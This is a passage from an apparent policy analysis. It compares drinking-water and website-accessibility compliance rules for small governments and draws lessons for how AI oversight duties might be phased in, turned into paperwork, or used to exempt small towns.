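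No state has been able to grant one of these variances, because the EPA has found every eligible rule affordable. The threshold is so high that water in a town with 1,200 accounts could cost about $1.3 million a year before it counted as unaffordable. That is two and a half times what the median small government spends on all its operations. In 2003, two advisory bodies recommended that the EPA consider a lower threshold. The agency asked for comments on changes in 2006, but its website still lists the 1998 method as current. A lighter duty does little for small governments if the test for getting it is this hard to pass.

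States can also grant exemptions, which give water systems more time to meet a standard if the delay does not create an unreasonable health risk. A system serving 3,300 people or fewer can get up to nine years. In May 2026, the EPA's *Extending the Compliance Deadline for the PFOA and PFOS Maximum Contaminant Levels* proposed a federal exemption for PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting industrial chemicals. Systems that requested it would have two more years to comply, until April 2031.

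In a July memo published by the Natural Resources Defense Council, Betanzo and Speight (2026) object that uncertainty about the deadline makes water systems put off treatment decisions when they could be designing equipment and placing orders now. If they are right, some systems will spend the extra years waiting to see whether the rule survives.

The 1996 law also required each state to develop a strategy for building small water systems' technical, managerial and financial capacity, or lose 20% of its annual federal grant for water loans. States must also train and certify the people who run the systems, and must set aside at least 15% of the loan money for systems serving 10,000 people or fewer if enough of them have projects ready. A failing system can merge with a neighbor or pay one to manage it, and an approved plan to do so suspends enforcement for two years. Partly through such mergers,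 the number of community systems fell from about 62,000 in 1980 to fewer than 50,000 in 2022.

Hill (2026), a witness for rural water systems, told Congress in February that technical assistance was the most cost-effective federal investment in small-system compliance. Rural water groups provide much of this assistance, so they have an interest in saying so. The number of community systems with health-based violations fell by about 15% between fiscal years 2017 and 2021, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of that drop came from the assistance. EPA water assistance programs have reached more than 5,000 communities since fiscal year 2023, while one program that sends advisers to struggling systems helped 119 small ones in 2023. Betanzo and Speight point out that several of the EPA's programs have funding for only one year at a time.

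Drinking water rules differ from AI rules most in who makes the technical judgments. The EPA decides how much arsenic is too much, a laboratory measures how much there is, and the clerk in a small town arranges the sample and compares the two numbers. Every community water system has the same duty, but federal scientists have already done the hardest part. Texas also imposes a uniform duty for AI, but without that support, since its law sets no minimum accuracy.

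### A website rule with two deadlines

The Justice Department's 2024 rule requires state and local governments to make their websites and mobile apps usable by people with disabilities. The sites and apps must meet a published technical standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 2.1, Level AA. Its requirements include text descriptions of images, which a blind resident's software can read aloud, and enough contrast between text and background.

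The standard is the same for every government, but the deadline depends on population:

| Government | Original deadline | Deadline since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 people or more | April 24, 2026 | April 26, 2027 |
| Fewer than 50,000 people, and all special districts | April 26, 2027 | April 26, 2028 |

The department announced the extension a week before the first deadline. It concluded that it had overestimated governments' staffing and technology. It had hoped that technology would do more of the repairs, but judged that generative AI could not yet fix inaccessible pages reliably at scale, a judgment that could soon be outdated.

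A population cutoff of 50,000 poorly identifies the governments that need help. About 96% of American cities and towns fall below it, so a village with one clerk has the same deadline as a city of 49,000 with a web team. Every special district gets the later deadline, even one that supplies water to a million people.

Accessibility organizations objected to any delay, partly because it would penalize institutions that had done the work on time. The department disagreed, but accepted that disabled residents may have to request accessible versions of some documents and wait for them. Some governments had also asked for more technical assistance, but the department extended the deadline instead because it had already published a good deal of guidance. A town with nobody who can edit a website's code may be in the same position when the extra year ends.

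A later deadline can still help a small town if larger cities and vendors act before then. The rule covers content that a government provides through a contractor, so cities need their vendors to fix what they sell. McCall (2026), in *Government customers will make accessibility your problem*, warned software companies about this in November. Sims (2026), in *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement*, argued that the extended timeline now looked tight. If large cities make a vendor repair its bill payment page by April 2027, a small town that uses the same page may get the repair a year before its own deadline.

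AI duties could follow the same order. A state could first require its largest cities to obtain and publish vendors' test results, and require small towns to consult them a year later. During the delay, the cities would produce results that a town clerk could use. This approach would not work for products that only small towns buy, or for the meter readings that every town has to take itself.

The rule could still change. NACo's *DOJ rule grants extension on ADA web-based accessibility requirements* (2026) reports that the department plans another rulemaking, which NACo supports, to reduce compliance costs. The department is also considering separate rules for schools, according to *DOJ Delays Website Accessibility Compliance for 1 Year* (2026) from AASA, the school superintendents' association. A town that spends money now may end up doing more than the final rule requires, so a cautious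 clerk has a reason to wait.

### How a duty turns into paperwork

Oversight laws usually require a document because an official elsewhere can check that it exists. Suppose a town must assess its billing software but has nobody who can. The manager finds a template, copies the vendor's description into it and signs. The state, which has no staff to read it closely, records that the town has complied. A year later, the manager reuses the assessment with a new date. The town can comply this way without anyone lying, even though no one has checked its bills against meter readings.

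Two school associations warned the Justice Department about the website deadlines. One wrote that they could push districts into "rapid, procedural box-checking". The other surveyed 60 of its members and found that many districts would probably need to hire staff and would struggle to pay for the work. Both associations had an interest in a delay, and the first was making a prediction.

The evidence from AI itself is firmer. More than half of the AI FactSheets that Kuehnert and colleagues scored contained no performance results, although each vendor had filled in the form. Dripping Springs adopted its AI policy despite council members' doubts that they understood the subject. The 1996 water law may be another example. Every state adopted a capacity strategy and kept its full grant, yet in 2021 nearly a third of community systems still had a violation for missed tests, late reports or similar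 failures. The strategies may have kept that share from being higher, but their adoption alone is not evidence that they did.

An exception for undue burdens can itself create paperwork. Under the website rule, the head of a government that claims the exception must consider all available resources and give the reasons in a written statement. In a small town, the person who writes the statement may also update the website. The Justice Department cited the time governments would spend on these statements as one reason for the extension.

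Water testing is less vulnerable to this problem because a town cannot easily substitute good writing for a laboratory result. The state also knows when a result is missing, though it may not know why. The EPA's data often don't show whether a test was never done or only reported late, and the agency warns that a missed test can hide a health problem. An AI law could similarly require records of checks instead of assessments. "We read 20 meters, and two estimates were off by more than 10%" takes less skill to write than an account of how an algorithm works, and it is far more useful to a state that is collecting results from other towns. A manager could still invent the readings, but the law would at least require something that an honest manager could do.

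### Residents whom an exemption leaves out

The Safe Drinking Water Act does not cover systems with fewer than 15 connections that serve fewer than 25 people, or homes with private wells. No federal rule requires anyone to test that water, so the people who drink it have to find out for themselves whether it is safe. This limit may be reasonable, since inspecting every well would be very expensive, but these people are no less vulnerable to arsenic than customers of larger systems.

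An AI law that exempted municipalities with fewer than 5,000 people would leave out about three-quarters of American cities and towns. It would also weaken the pressure on vendors that specialize in small customers, because a company that sells billing software only to villages would have no buyers legally required to ask for its error rate.

A regulator with few staff can still argue for starting with large governments. In the EPA's 2021 data, 7.0% of rural water systems had a health-based violation, compared with 4.5% of urban ones. But the systems with violations served 5.1% of the rural population and 8.2% of the urban population, because one failure in a big city affects so many people. Inspecting cities first would therefore protect more residents per visit. That doesn't justify exempting small systems, because a lower average rate doesn't help a rural family whose water fails the standard.

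A town's population can also understate how many people an AI system puts at risk. Eatonville's license plate cameras record everyone who drives past them, so a law that exempted the town because it is small would also remove protection for drivers who live elsewhere.
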